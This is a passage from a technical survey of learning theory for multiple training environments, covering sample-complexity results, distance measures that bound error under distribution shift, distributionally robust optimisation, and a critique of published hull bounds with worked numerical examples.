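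Haghtalab and colleagues prove that when some predictor in H makes no errors, about log k rounds are necessary and sufficient to achieve the smallest sample size. In the general case, they achieve a sample size of order (d + k)/τ² in about √k rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 10 rounds for 100 environments, compared with about 1,800 for the game of Zhang and colleagues.

In domain generalisation the data are usually a fixed collection, such as the archives of several hospitals. Awasthi and colleagues point out that any learner whose datasets were sampled in advance needs on the order of dk/τ² examples in the worst case. With the figures in the table, that is 40 million examples instead of 440,000. In the worst case, environments differ greatly in difficulty and data from one give no information about the others. Real collections may need fewer examples, but the additive rate does not automatically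 apply to them.

When inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, as with medical scans that a specialist has to read, a learner can save labels by requesting them only for inputs on which the remaining plausible predictors disagree. Zhang and Zhou show that when ν is much smaller than τ, the number of labels can be of order θ(d + k)log(1/τ), where θ measures how widely nearly equivalent predictors disagree. If θ is 2, that is about 6,600 labels. For unfavourable distributions, θ can be as large as 1/τ, which eliminates the saving.

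### The price of a fixed answer

The game produces a randomised predictor, and the guarantee applies to its error averaged over the random choice. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, show how far the error of a single predictor can exceed that average. Suppose there are 100 clinics, each with its own type of patient, and 100 predictors, each wrong about a different type and right about the rest. Choosing a predictor at random for every patient gives an error rate of 1% at each clinic. But if the clinics draw one predictor at random and all use it, it will be wrong about every patient at one clinic.

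A majority vote over the predictors would be right at every clinic in this example, but replacing a randomised predictor with a fixed one is difficult in general. If the fixed predictor has to come from H, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed in the worst case returns to order dk/τ². If it may lie outside H, as a majority vote usually does, the difficulty is computational. Larsen and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a fixed predictor that meets the target, even when given the exact distribution of every environment.

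Their proof relies on environments that label the same input differently. When the label probabilities at each input are the same in all environments, and the set of possible inputs is finite, they give an efficient conversion that needs only about k/τ² more examples. For each input, it draws a predictor at random and always uses that predictor's answer. In an environment that spreads its probability over many inputs, the draws that raise the error and those that lower it nearly cancel. The algorithm uses the extra examples to find inputs common enough to prevent this.

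Deterministic predictors are also possible in multi-group learning, a related problem in which one predictor has to do well on many overlapping groups within a single population. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an algorithm that outputs such a predictor. It also proves that even randomised predictors need at least on the order of (dG + dH)/τ² samples, where dG and dH are the VC dimensions of the groups and of the predictors.

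### Complexity has to be bounded on the mixtures

The VC dimension of H does not depend on the distribution, so the same value applies to every mixture. Many modern bounds instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well predictors in H can fit random noise on a sample from a particular distribution. It can be much smaller on real data than the VC dimension suggests, and it also applies to predictors with numerical outputs.

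A bound on risk that holds in every training environment also holds on every mixture of them, but Zhang and colleagues prove that a bound on this complexity may not. They take k environments that share no inputs and a class H that can behave in any permitted way on each environment's inputs, independently of the others. For example, each hospital might use its own record format, and the model might have a separate module for each. Within one hospital only one module matters, so the class looks simple, but on the equal mixture all k modules matter. For a given sample size, the complexity on the mixture is then about √k times as high as in a single environment, and it takes about k times as many examples to reduce it to the same level.

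Under this weaker assumption, the number of samples needed in the worst case is again of order dk/τ². The positive result for Rademacher complexity therefore assumes a bound on every mixture in the hull. The risk in a mixture cannot exceed the largest risk among its component environments, but its complexity can exceed the largest complexity among them. A low complexity bound in each environment therefore may not justify a small pooled sample.

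### Noisy labels

With one environment, a moderate amount of label noise does not change the order of the cost much. If the best predictor belongs to H and each label is wrong with probability at most 1/4, say, then about d/τ examples are enough, as with clean labels. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether k environments with the same best predictor could share this faster rate. They prove that the order is instead

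d/τ + k × min(1/τ², d/τ).

The additional term is the number of examples needed to check whether a predictor that works in some environments also works in the others. In each environment, telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Learning an environment from scratch instead takes d/τ. For d = 1000, k = 100 and τ = 0.05, learning takes d/τ = 20,000 examples and checking takes k/τ² = 40,000. At τ = 0.01, learning takes 100,000 and checking takes 1,000,000, or about 90% of the data.

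The lower bound holds even if the learner is allowed to return a different predictor for each environment, so requiring a single predictor cannot make the problem easier. A stricter goal is for the predictor to come within τ of the lowest possible error in each environment separately. When those lowest errors are unknown, this goal requires at least another k√d/τ examples, or about 63,000 at τ = 0.05.

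### What the restriction to mixtures saves

The additive rate also depends on the choice of targets. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) allow any target, motivated by rural clinics that have no data of their own. Since no absolute guarantee is possible, they use a relative one. They assume some predictor in H has error at most α in every training environment, and collect all predictors in H with error at most β in each, where β is larger than α. On any target, the learner's output must do about as well as the worst predictor in this collection. If those predictors disagree widely on the target, the guarantee may be worthless.

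This goal requires on the order of kd × β/(β − α)² examples, up to logarithmic factors. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, that is 4 million examples for the values of d and k used above. The factor of kd can disappear if the class is closed under majority votes and β is more than 2α, but most classes are not closed in this way.

The amount of data needed falls sharply if the comparison also includes predictors that miss the threshold β in a small fraction of the training environments. Allowing failures in 10% of them reduces the figure to 400,000, and it no longer grows with k. The guarantee is weaker, since the worst predictor in a larger collection may do worse on the target. Dwork and colleagues prove that a labelled sample from the target does not reduce the data needed in the worst case until the sample is nearly large enough to train on by itself.

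## Which measures of distance turn closeness into a bound on error?

A target Q outside the hull is not a mixture of the training distributions, so the identity for mixtures does not give its risk. One can still pick a mixture P close to Q, compute the risk of h in P from the training risks, and bound how much higher the risk in Q could be. This works only for some measures of distance, because two distributions can be close under other measures while a predictor errs far more often on one than on the other.

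### The common principle

Let ℓh be the function that gives the loss of h on each input-label pair. The risk of h in an environment is the average of ℓh there. Now choose a set F of functions on input-label pairs, compare each function's average under P with its average under Q, and let D(P, Q) be the largest difference. If F contains ℓh, the difference in risk is one of the differences compared, so it cannot exceed the largest:

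R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + D(P, Q).

Distances of this form are called integral probability metrics. The bound holds for every mixture P, so we can use the mixture that makes the right side smallest. If we know only that the hull distance is at most γ, we have to use the largest training risk plus γ.

A larger F covers more losses but also makes the distance larger. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) takes F to be the loss functions of all the predictors under consideration, which is just large enough. But this distance compares input-label pairs, so estimating it requires labels from the target, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) point out in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*. If all environments share one labelling rule, the loss depends on the input alone and a distance between input distributions is enough, though F must then contain the errors of h measured against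 that rule. *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment* (2017) states this condition explicitly.

### Total variation and the three-input example

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, D is total variation, because the largest difference comes from the function that is 1 wherever Q gives more probability than P and 0 elsewhere. Dividing a loss between 0 and M by M puts it in F, so the bound becomes R(h, P) + M × TV(P, Q). This holds for any such loss, any predictor and any labels, provided the distance is between distributions over input-label pairs.

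In the three-input example, take the target Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which gives the new input c probability 0.1. The predictor h errs on b and c, so its true risk is 0.4. Every mixture of the training distributions gives c probability zero, so the hull distance is at least 0.1, and several mixtures are exactly that close. One is (0.7, 0.3, 0), where h has risk 0.3, so the bound is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which equals the true risk. Another is (0.6, 0.4, 0), where h has risk 0.4, so the bound is looser, at 0.5.

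The nearest mixture is therefore not always the one to use. P1 is 0.3 away from Q, three times as far as the nearest mixtures, but h has a risk of only 0.1 on P1, so P1 also gives a bound of 0.4.

A user who knows only that γ = 0.1 can bound the risk of h by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. No smaller bound would be valid, because the target (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is also 0.1 from the hull and h has risk 0.5 there.

Total variation has two weaknesses, which Redko and colleagues describe. Finite samples cannot estimate it for arbitrary distributions. Two sets of photographs from the same camera will normally have no image in common, so the observed total variation is 1 even though the true value is zero. It also ignores what the predictors can do. Changing one pixel in every photograph can push total variation to 1 without altering a single prediction. (The theorem they quote also adds twice the total variation,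 which gives 0.5 instead of 0.4 for Q.)

### Counting how far the inputs move

The Wasserstein distance is small when every photograph changes by one pixel. It is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn P into Q. To get a bound, pair each draw from P with a draw from Q according to the cheapest way of moving the probability. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average changes by at most L times the average distance moved:

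R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + L × W(P, Q).

This fits the common principle, with F as the set of functions whose slope is at most 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) gives bounds of this kind for one or several training environments.

A loss with limited slope is called Lipschitz, and this condition restricts the labelling rule as well as the predictor. Suppose a predictor's output changes by at most 2 per unit of input and the correct answer by at most 3. The absolute loss then changes by at most 5 per unit, so if the inputs move by 0.02 on average, the risk rises by at most 0.1. A user can check the predictor's slope, but must assume a limit on the labelling rule's slope where there is no training data.

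The 0–1 loss does not meet this condition because it jumps between 0 and 1. Suppose the inputs are measurements with a = 0, b = 2 and c = 0.01. Turning (0.7, 0.3, 0) into Q requires moving a tenth of the probability from a to c, a distance of 0.01, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. The error rate of h still rises by 0.1. Moving c closer to a makes the Wasserstein distance arbitrarily small, but the error rate rises by the same amount, so no fixed L works. The problem is usually avoided by bounding a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as a correct prediction becomes more confident. This loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate.

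### Kernel distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. Weighted sums of such scores form a space of functions, each with a norm that measures its size and roughness. In this space, the average of a function f under P is the inner product of f with the average similarity profile of P. The difference between f's averages under P and Q is therefore at most the norm of f times the distance between the two profiles, and that distance is the MMD. The bound is

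R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + ‖ℓh‖ × MMD(P, Q).

The simplest kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the square root of the summed squared differences in probability, and the norm of ℓh is the square root of its summed squares. Between Q and the mixture (0.7, 0.3, 0), the MMD is √0.02, or about 0.14. The loss of h is 0, 1, 1 on the three inputs, so its norm is √2. The product of the MMD and the norm is 0.2, and adding the expected loss of 0.3 under the mixture gives a bound of 0.5. No other mixture gives a smaller bound, so the MMD bound is looser than the total variation bound in this example.

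MMD is easy to estimate because it only requires averaging the kernel over pairs of inputs. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) gives a closed formula for the estimate, whereas its estimate of the Wasserstein distance requires solving a linear program. The weakness of the MMD bound is that it depends on the norm of the loss. Redko and colleagues state the bound for losses with norm at most 1, but the norm depends on the labelling rule everywhere, including where there are no training data. With a smooth kernel such as the Gaussian, a discontinuous loss is not in the kernel's function space at all. A small MMD therefore guarantees little about the error unless there is reason to expect a small norm.

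### Bounds from density ratios

Reweighting the training distribution also relates the two risks. Let w = Q/P be the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P give to a pair. If every pair that can occur under Q can also occur under P, the risk in Q equals the average of w × ℓh under P. The bounds below limit this average using a summary of how large w gets.

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of log w under Q. A standard inequality states that for any t > 0, t times the average of a function f under Q is at most KL plus the logarithm of the average of exp(tf) under P. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma limits that logarithm to tR(h, P) + t²/8. Dividing by t gives

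R(h, Q) − R(h, P) ≤ KL/t + t/8,

and the best choice, t = √(8KL), makes the right side √(KL/2). The same result follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to √(KL/2). For a given mixture, the KL bound is therefore never better than the one from total variation. It is useful when KL is easier to calculate, as it is for two normal distributions.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under P. Because w − 1 averages to zero under P, we can subtract the constant R(h, P) from the loss and write the difference in risk as the average of (w − 1)(ℓh − R(h, P)) under P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(χ² × V), where V is the variance of the loss under P. A predictor that rarely errs has a small variance, so its bound is tighter.

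Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh use Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α > 1, in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012). Let dα be the sum of Q^α/P^(α−1) over all inputs, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). For a loss between 0 and M, their bound is

R(h, Q) ≤ (dα × R(h, P))^((α−1)/α) × M^(1/α).

The proof rewrites each term Q × ℓh as the product of Q/P^((α−1)/α) and P^((α−1)/α) × ℓh. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, separates the two factors, and the limit M on the loss completes the proof. As α grows, dα approaches the largest value of w, and the bound becomes that value times the training risk. This bound multiplies the training risk by a factor, whereas the others, like most of those that Redko and colleagues tabulate, add terms to it.

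The table compares the bounds on two targets that contain no new inputs. One is (0.5, 0.5, 0), whose nearest mixture is P2, on which h has risk 0.4. The other is the patients of a hypothetical clinic that treats only women, drawn from a population that is half men and half women, so w is 2 for women and 0 for men. A diagnostic model has a 1% error rate on the full population.

| Bound | Target (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Women-only clinic |
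|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| KL | 0.501 | 0.599 |
| Chi-squared | 0.500 | 0.109 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 0.645 | 0.141 |
| Rényi, α = ∞ | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| True risk | 0.500 | at most 0.020 |

For the clinic, total variation is 0.5, and the bound has to allow for the possibility that every woman who replaces a man is misdiagnosed. The largest ratio gives a much tighter bound, because doubling the share of women can at most double the error rate.

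But a single rare input can make the bound based on the largest ratio uninformative. If one condition has probability 0.0001 in training and 0.01 at the target, and everything else stays in proportion, the largest ratio is 100. For a model with a 1% training error rate, the bound on target error is then 100%. Total variation is about 0.01 in this case, which gives a bound of about 2%.

Mansour and colleagues also prove that their bound is nearly tight. They construct a bad target by multiplying the probability of every misclassified input by the same factor and scaling down the rest. With α = 2, a training error of 1% and d2 at most 2, this target has an error rate of 10%, while their upper bound is 14.1%. The chi-squared bound gives 10.9%, which is the exact worst case. Both bounds use the same information, since d2 = 1 + χ², but for losses between 0 and 1 the chi-squared bound is never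 looser than the Rényi bound with α = 2.

The Rényi bound also extends the guarantee for separately trained predictors to targets that are not exact mixtures of the training distributions. If each predictor has risk at most r on its own training distribution, some density-weighted combination has risk at most about r times the largest density ratio between the target and its best-matching mixture. If r is 10% and the largest ratio is 1.5, the bound is about 15%. Mansour and colleagues prove this even when nobody knows the target in advance. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) has a similar extension for numerical predictions.

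None of these density-ratio bounds works for Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Every mixture gives c probability 0, so the ratio there is 0.1/0 and all three divergences are infinite. They would still be infinite if only one in a million of the target's inputs were new. Hoffman and colleagues define Rényi divergence over input-label pairs, so a familiar input with a label it never had in training also makes the divergence infinite.

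Swapping P and Q in the ratio avoids the problem for KL, because total variation is symmetric and Pinsker's inequality holds in either order. The KL divergence of (0.7, 0.3, 0) from Q is about 0.108, which gives a finite bound of 0.53, though this is still looser than the 0.4 from total variation.

### What each bound requires

The table summarises the conditions. Its third column assumes that all environments share one labelling rule.

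| Distance | Condition on the loss | Estimation from unlabelled inputs | When it is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Between 0 and a known maximum | No reliable general method | Never; at most 1 |
| Wasserstein | Limited slope | Possible, but slow in many dimensions | Only if the average distance to move is infinite |
| MMD | In the kernel's function space, with a known norm | Easy | Never, for a bounded kernel |
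| KL | Between 0 and a known maximum | Hard, especially in many dimensions | If the target contains anything the mixture lacks |
| Chi-squared | Finite variance under the mixture | Hard, as for KL | As for KL |
| Rényi, α > 1 | Between 0 and a known maximum | Hard, as for KL | As for KL |

The last column gives the most common reason that the density-ratio measures are infinite. They can also be infinite when the ratio is finite everywhere but unbounded.

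Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an integral probability metric and a φ-divergence (a measure based on density ratios, such as KL or chi-squared). A user who expects new inputs generally has to assume some smoothness in the loss or use a distance that is hard to estimate. The H-divergence, which Albuquerque and colleagues use in their hull bound, is a compromise that compares distributions only on the events a chosen class of classifiers can pick out.

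### Training against a ball of distributions

The bounds so far apply to a finished predictor, but distributionally robust optimisation uses the same idea in training. It minimises the highest risk over a set of distributions. Group DRO uses the hull as this set, but the set is often a ball, which contains every distribution within a stated distance of a centre. If the target is in the ball, the predictor's risk on it is at most the highest risk over the ball, which is the quantity that training minimises. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) contrasts this approach with ERM, which uses the observed sample alone.

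The choice of distance affects which predictor training selects. If the loss is 0–1 and the ball uses KL or another density-ratio measure, the worst distribution in the ball puts as much probability as possible on the inputs that the predictor gets wrong. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the predictor's error rate at the centre, so the predictor with the lowest error at the centre also has the lowest worst-case error, and robust training gains nothing over ERM. The two methods can differ under cross-entropy, because the loss then takes more than two values. For a Wasserstein ball of radius γ, the worst-case risk is at most the ordinary risk plus γ times the maximum slope of the loss, so training favours predictors whose loss changes slowly as inputs move.

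The ball can also contain sets of weights on the environments instead of distributions over inputs, so that new inputs no longer make the divergence infinite. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) applies the KL bound to weights over environments created by transforming the training data, and also gives a formula for the exact worst case. With equal weights on P1 and P2, h has an average risk of 0.25. A KL ball of radius 0.131 around those weights allows up to three quarters of the weight on P2, so the exact worst case is 0.325. The square-root bound gives 0.506, which is looser than the bound of 0.4 that already holds for every mixture.

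Where to centre the ball depends on the targets one expects. In the earlier example of twenty- and sixty-year-old patients, pooling equal amounts of data gives a mixture of the two ages. The Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution halfway between the two groups in Wasserstein distance, consists entirely of forty-year-olds. This is 20 years away from the pooled distribution, however much data the clinic collects. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) proves more generally that a ball centred on the pooled data can contain the barycentre only if its radius does not shrink to zero, while a ball centred on the estimated barycentre can shrink as data accumulate. This favours the barycentre only if the target is likely to be near it. If the target is the pooled mixture, the pooled data are the better centre.

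*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* discusses another option, the intersection of balls around each training environment. This excludes targets that are close to one environment but far from another. But the user has to choose a radius for every environment, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of environments.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), Jo, Kim and Chae build a set of distributions that surrounds the whole hull. As in Group DRO, the set allows any weights on the groups, but it also allows each group's distribution to change within a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far any single example may move. They measure movement in the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and labels cannot change. They reject density-ratio balls because such a ball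 around a finite sample can only reweight the examples already in the sample.

Each training step draws an example from a randomly chosen group and shifts the example's features slightly, within the allowed radius, in the direction that raises the loss. It then increases that group's weight according to the loss and updates the network. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group of 100 examples gets ten times the radius of a group of 10,000.

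Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing the smallest group between training and testing, which takes the target outside the hull. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Smallest group in testing | Group DRO | Jo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Upright | Rotated by 90° | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl | Seabirds | 91.7 | 93.7 |
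| CelebA | No glasses | Glasses | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The CelebA result is the most informative. Group DRO reaches 89.3% accuracy there without the shift. Adding glasses to one small group lowers that accuracy by about 30 points, and the larger set recovers 12 of them. The gain on digits is less certain because Group DRO's accuracy varied by about 8 points across three runs. Average accuracy barely changes, falling by about one point on CelebA.

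These results do not show that the test distributions were inside the set. Nobody measured how far glasses move a face in the network's feature space, and Jo and colleagues chose the radius with a tuning procedure. The features also change during training. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the final weights by ten would leave the network's predictions unchanged, but a fixed radius would then cover only a tenth of the original movement.

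## How do the published bounds for environments near the hull work?

Most published bounds for targets near the hull measure distance with the H-divergence. They build on a domain adaptation bound for one training environment and one target, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*.

### The bound for one training environment

The H-divergence between P and Q is the largest value of |P(g = 1) − Q(g = 1)| over all classifiers g in the class, where P(g = 1) is the probability that g outputs 1 on an input from P. It doesn't depend on labels, and one can estimate it by training a classifier from the class to distinguish inputs from P from those from Q. If the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, and the best classifier misclassifies a fraction e of an equal mix of inputs from P and Q, the divergence is 1 − 2e. Error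 rates of 50% and 10% therefore give divergences of 0 and 0.8.

Ben-David and colleagues apply this idea to disagreements between predictors. Any two predictors in H disagree on some set of inputs. Let D(P, Q) be the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any such set, which papers call the HΔH-divergence. The bound, which Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) restate in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, is then

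R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + D(P, Q) + λ.

Here λ is the ideal joint error, the smallest sum of risks that one predictor in H achieves on P and Q. The proof for 0–1 loss compares h with that ideal predictor, g, in three steps:

1. If h is wrong on a draw from Q, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree. So R(h, Q) is at most R(g, Q) plus the probability under Q that they disagree.
2. By the definition of D, that probability is at most D(P, Q) higher under Q than under P.
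3. If h and g disagree on a draw from P, at least one of them is wrong. So the probability of disagreement under P is at most R(h, P) + R(g, P).

Adding these up gives the bound, because R(g, P) + R(g, Q) = λ. The argument doesn't restrict the labels, so the bound holds even if the two environments' labels conflict, but λ is then large and the bound is weak.

A richer class H has more disagreements between its predictors, so D grows, but it is also more likely to contain a predictor that does well on both environments, so λ shrinks. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) describe the two extremes in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*: the H-divergence between any two distributions is zero if H contains only constant predictors, and is the total variation distance if H contains all predictors.

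The three-input example shows both effects. Training uses P2 = (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the target is Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The predictor h, which always outputs 0, has risk 0.4 under both distributions.

| Predictors in H | D(P2, Q) | λ | Bound on R(h, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Always 0; the correct rule (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| All eight predictors | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

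In the second row, the two predictors disagree on both b and c, which have a combined probability of 0.4 in each environment. The target therefore lies at distance zero, even though it contains an input that never appeared in training. This works because every predictor in that class gives b and c the same label, which is correct in this case. If c had label 0, λ would rise to 0.1.

A user can estimate D only with unlabelled target inputs, and λ only with target labels. Zhao and colleagues add that λ is usually intractable to compute for practical hypothesis classes, so people tend to assume it is small. Using measured risks and divergences in place of the true ones adds a term of order √(d log(n)/n) to the bound, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples from each environment. Ignoring constants, for d = 1000 this term is about 0.34 with 100,000 examples and 0.04 with ten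 million.

### Two mixtures are no further apart than the spread

With several training environments, the spread ε is the largest D(Pi, Pj). Albuquerque and colleagues base their hull bound on the lemma that any two mixtures of the training environments are at most ε apart.

To prove it, take a mixture M with weights π1 to πk, a second mixture M′ with weights ρ1 to ρk, and any event A. The probability M(A) is the sum of πiPi(A), and multiplying that sum by ρ1 + … + ρk = 1 leaves it unchanged. Treating M′(A) in the same way gives

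M(A) − M′(A) = the sum, over all pairs i and j, of πiρj × [Pi(A) − Pj(A)].

The products πiρj are non-negative and sum to one, so the right side is a weighted average of differences between training environments. If A is a set on which two predictors disagree, each of those differences is at most ε, so their average is too. Since this holds for every such A, D(M, M′) ≤ ε.

The argument works for any distance defined as the largest difference between averages, so the lemma also holds for total variation, the Wasserstein distance and MMD.

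The lemma is loose for mixtures with similar weights. The weight that both mixtures place on the same environment cancels, so the distance between them is at most ε times the total variation between their weights. In the three-input example with all eight predictors, D is total variation and ε = 0.3. The mixtures with three quarters and one quarter of their weight on P1 are (0.825, 0.175, 0) and (0.675, 0.325, 0), which are only 0.15 apart.

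### The hull theorem, term by term

Let M be the mixture nearest to the target Q, with weights π1 to πk. The main theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues is

R(h, Q) ≤ π1R(h, P1) + … + πkR(h, Pk) + γ + ε + m.

The first part averages the training risks with the weights of M. The hull distance γ is D(M, Q), and ε is the spread. The last term, m, measures how much the labelling rule in the target differs from the combined rule of the training environments, and it is zero if all environments share one rule. For predictors whose outputs lie anywhere between 0 and 1, D uses the sets on which two outputs differ by more than some threshold. (The published definition of the divergence includes a factor of 2 that the proof does not need. The published statement also measures γ on H itself, while the proof uses disagreements.)

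The derivation starts from a bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for two environments. It resembles the bound of Ben-David and colleagues but has a label mismatch term in place of λ. For M and Q it gives

R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, M) + γ + m.

Albuquerque and colleagues then replace R(h, M) + γ with an average over the training environments, in which Pi contributes πi × [R(h, Pi) + D(Pi, Q)]. By the triangle inequality, D(Pi, Q) is at most D(Pi, M) + D(M, Q). The lemma bounds D(Pi, M) by ε, because a single training environment is also a mixture, and D(M, Q) is γ. Averaging over the environments gives the theorem.

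For targets inside the hull with shared labels, γ and m vanish, which leaves their corollary: the weighted training risk plus ε.

### When ε is needed

For the weights of the nearest mixture, the last line of the proof is unnecessary. With shared labels, R(h, M) equals the weighted average of the training risks, by the identity for mixtures, and substituting this average for R(h, M) gives the same bound without ε.

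This is why the earlier bound of 0.55 for the equal mixture was 0.3 too high. The same happens outside the hull. For Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and one of its nearest mixtures, (0.7, 0.3, 0), the theorem gives 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7, while the version without ε gives 0.4, which is the true risk.

The extra term can also increase the bound when we add useful data. Albuquerque and colleagues recommend diverse training data because more environments make the target more likely to lie in the hull. Suppose we add a third environment, P3 = (0, 0, 1), to the example. Q is then an exact mixture of the training environments, so γ falls from 0.1 to zero. However, P3 shares no inputs with the other two, so ε rises from 0.3 to 1 and the theorem's bound rises from 0.7 to 1.4. Without ε, the bound would stay at 0.4.

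The spread does have a role when someone fixes the weights before the target is known. Sicilia and colleagues prove a version for this case. They write down the bound of Ben-David and colleagues for each training environment, average the k bounds with any weights φ1 to φk, and use the triangle inequality as before:

R(h, Q) ≤ φ1R(h, P1) + … + φkR(h, Pk) + γ + ε + (φ1λ1 + … + φkλk).

Each λi is the ideal joint error for Pi and the target, and a different predictor may achieve it for each i, so no single predictor has to do well in every training environment. The weights φ do not depend on the target, so the identity cannot remove ε. For example, if all the weight is on P1 and the target is P2, the weighted training risk is 0.1 and the true risk is 0.4, so the bound would be false without the 0.3 from ε.

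Even here, someone who knows the risk in every training environment can usually get a better bound from the largest training risk plus γ. Suppose one labelling rule covers all environments and belongs to H. The errors of h are then disagreements between two members of H, so no two training risks differ by more than ε. The largest training risk is therefore at most any weighted average plus ε. In the example with equal weights, the bound from the largest risk is 0.4 + γ, while the bound from the weighted average is 0.55 + γ.

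The version with ε is useful when some of the training risks are unknown. Suppose one hospital has labelled scans and ten others have only unlabelled ones. Estimating ε takes no labels, so putting all the weight on the labelled hospital gives a bound for every mixture of the eleven. If a developer knows only the pooled error rate, the sharper form of the lemma helps, because the total variation between the pooled weights and any others is at most 1 minus the smallest pooled weight. With equal weights on P1 and P2, only half of ε is needed, and the bound for mixtures is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4, which is the exact worst case.

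### The labelling rule has to belong to H

The theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues needs an assumption that its statement leaves out. Suppose H contains only the predictor that always outputs 0, every training input has label 0, and every target input has label 1. A single labelling rule can assign both labels if no target input appears in training, for instance if the training environments produce only a and the target produces only c. Every distance D is zero because H contains no two predictors that disagree, so γ = ε = 0. The training risks are also zero, and m is zero because the labelling rule is shared. The theorem therefore bounds the target error by 0, but the actual error rate is 1.

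Adding the predictor that always outputs 1 leaves the distances at zero, because the two predictors disagree on every input, and the set of all inputs has probability 1 in every environment.

The gap comes from the bound for two environments. Zhao and colleagues prove a lemma about disagreements between members of H, then apply it to the disagreement between h and a labelling rule. That step is valid if the labelling rule belongs to H, or if the distance also covers the sets on which predictors differ from the rule. The corollary for targets inside the hull holds without either condition because it follows directly from the identity for mixtures. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues also still holds, since the constant predictor has risk 0 in training and 1 in the target, so λ equals 1.

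Requiring the rule to be in H removes the main advantage that Zhao and colleagues see in their label term. They introduced this term to avoid λ, which they consider pessimistic, and argue that their bound is sometimes tighter. Suppose the loss is 0–1, labels are deterministic, and the training environment's labelling rule belongs to H. That rule makes no errors in training, and its risk in the target is the probability that the two environments' rules differ there, so λ is at most that probability. The same reasoning applies with the environments swapped, so λ is never larger than the label term in the cases that the repaired proof covers.

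An example from Zhao and colleagues fits this conclusion. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. Each predictor in H outputs 0 on one interval and 1 everywhere else. They put the label term at 1/2 and λ at 1. However, the predictor that outputs 0 only between −1 and −1/2 makes no errors on the training distribution and is wrong on half of the target, so λ is at most 1/2, the value of the label term.

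A sound version of the hull bound therefore keeps λ and drops ε:

R(h, Q) ≤ π1R(h, P1) + … + πkR(h, Pk) + γ + λ.

It follows from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues for M and Q and the identity for mixtures. λ is the ideal joint error for M and Q, which is zero if a single rule in H labels both environments correctly.

### Replacing the hull with an intersection of balls

The proof of the fixed-weight bound requires only a reference distribution S whose average distance from the training environments, weighted by φ, is at most ε. It does not use the fact that M is a mixture. Sicilia and colleagues therefore replace the hull with the set of all distributions within ε of every training environment, which is the intersection of k balls of radius ε centred on the training environments. By the lemma, this intersection contains every mixture. A distribution more than ε from every training environment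 always violates the condition on the average distance.

They use uniform distributions to show that the new set can be larger than the hull. P1 is uniform between 0 and 2, P2 is uniform between 2 and 4, and S is uniform between 1 and 3. Each predictor outputs 1 up to some threshold and 0 after it, so two predictors disagree on an interval. The interval from 0 to 2 contains all of P1 and essentially none of P2, so ε is 1. S is at distance 1/2 from both P1 and P2, so it belongs to the intersection. But S is not a mixture of P1 and P2, because every such mixture gives the interval from 1 to 3 a probability of 1/2, while S gives it a probability of 1. S is at distance 1/2 from the hull and distance zero from the intersection.

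Enlarging the reference set can't make the bound worse, because the nearest reference distribution can't get farther from the target. In this example, the bound falls from the training risk plus 1.5 to the training risk plus 1, but neither rules out any error rate. The nearest-mixture bound without ε is the training risk plus 0.5.

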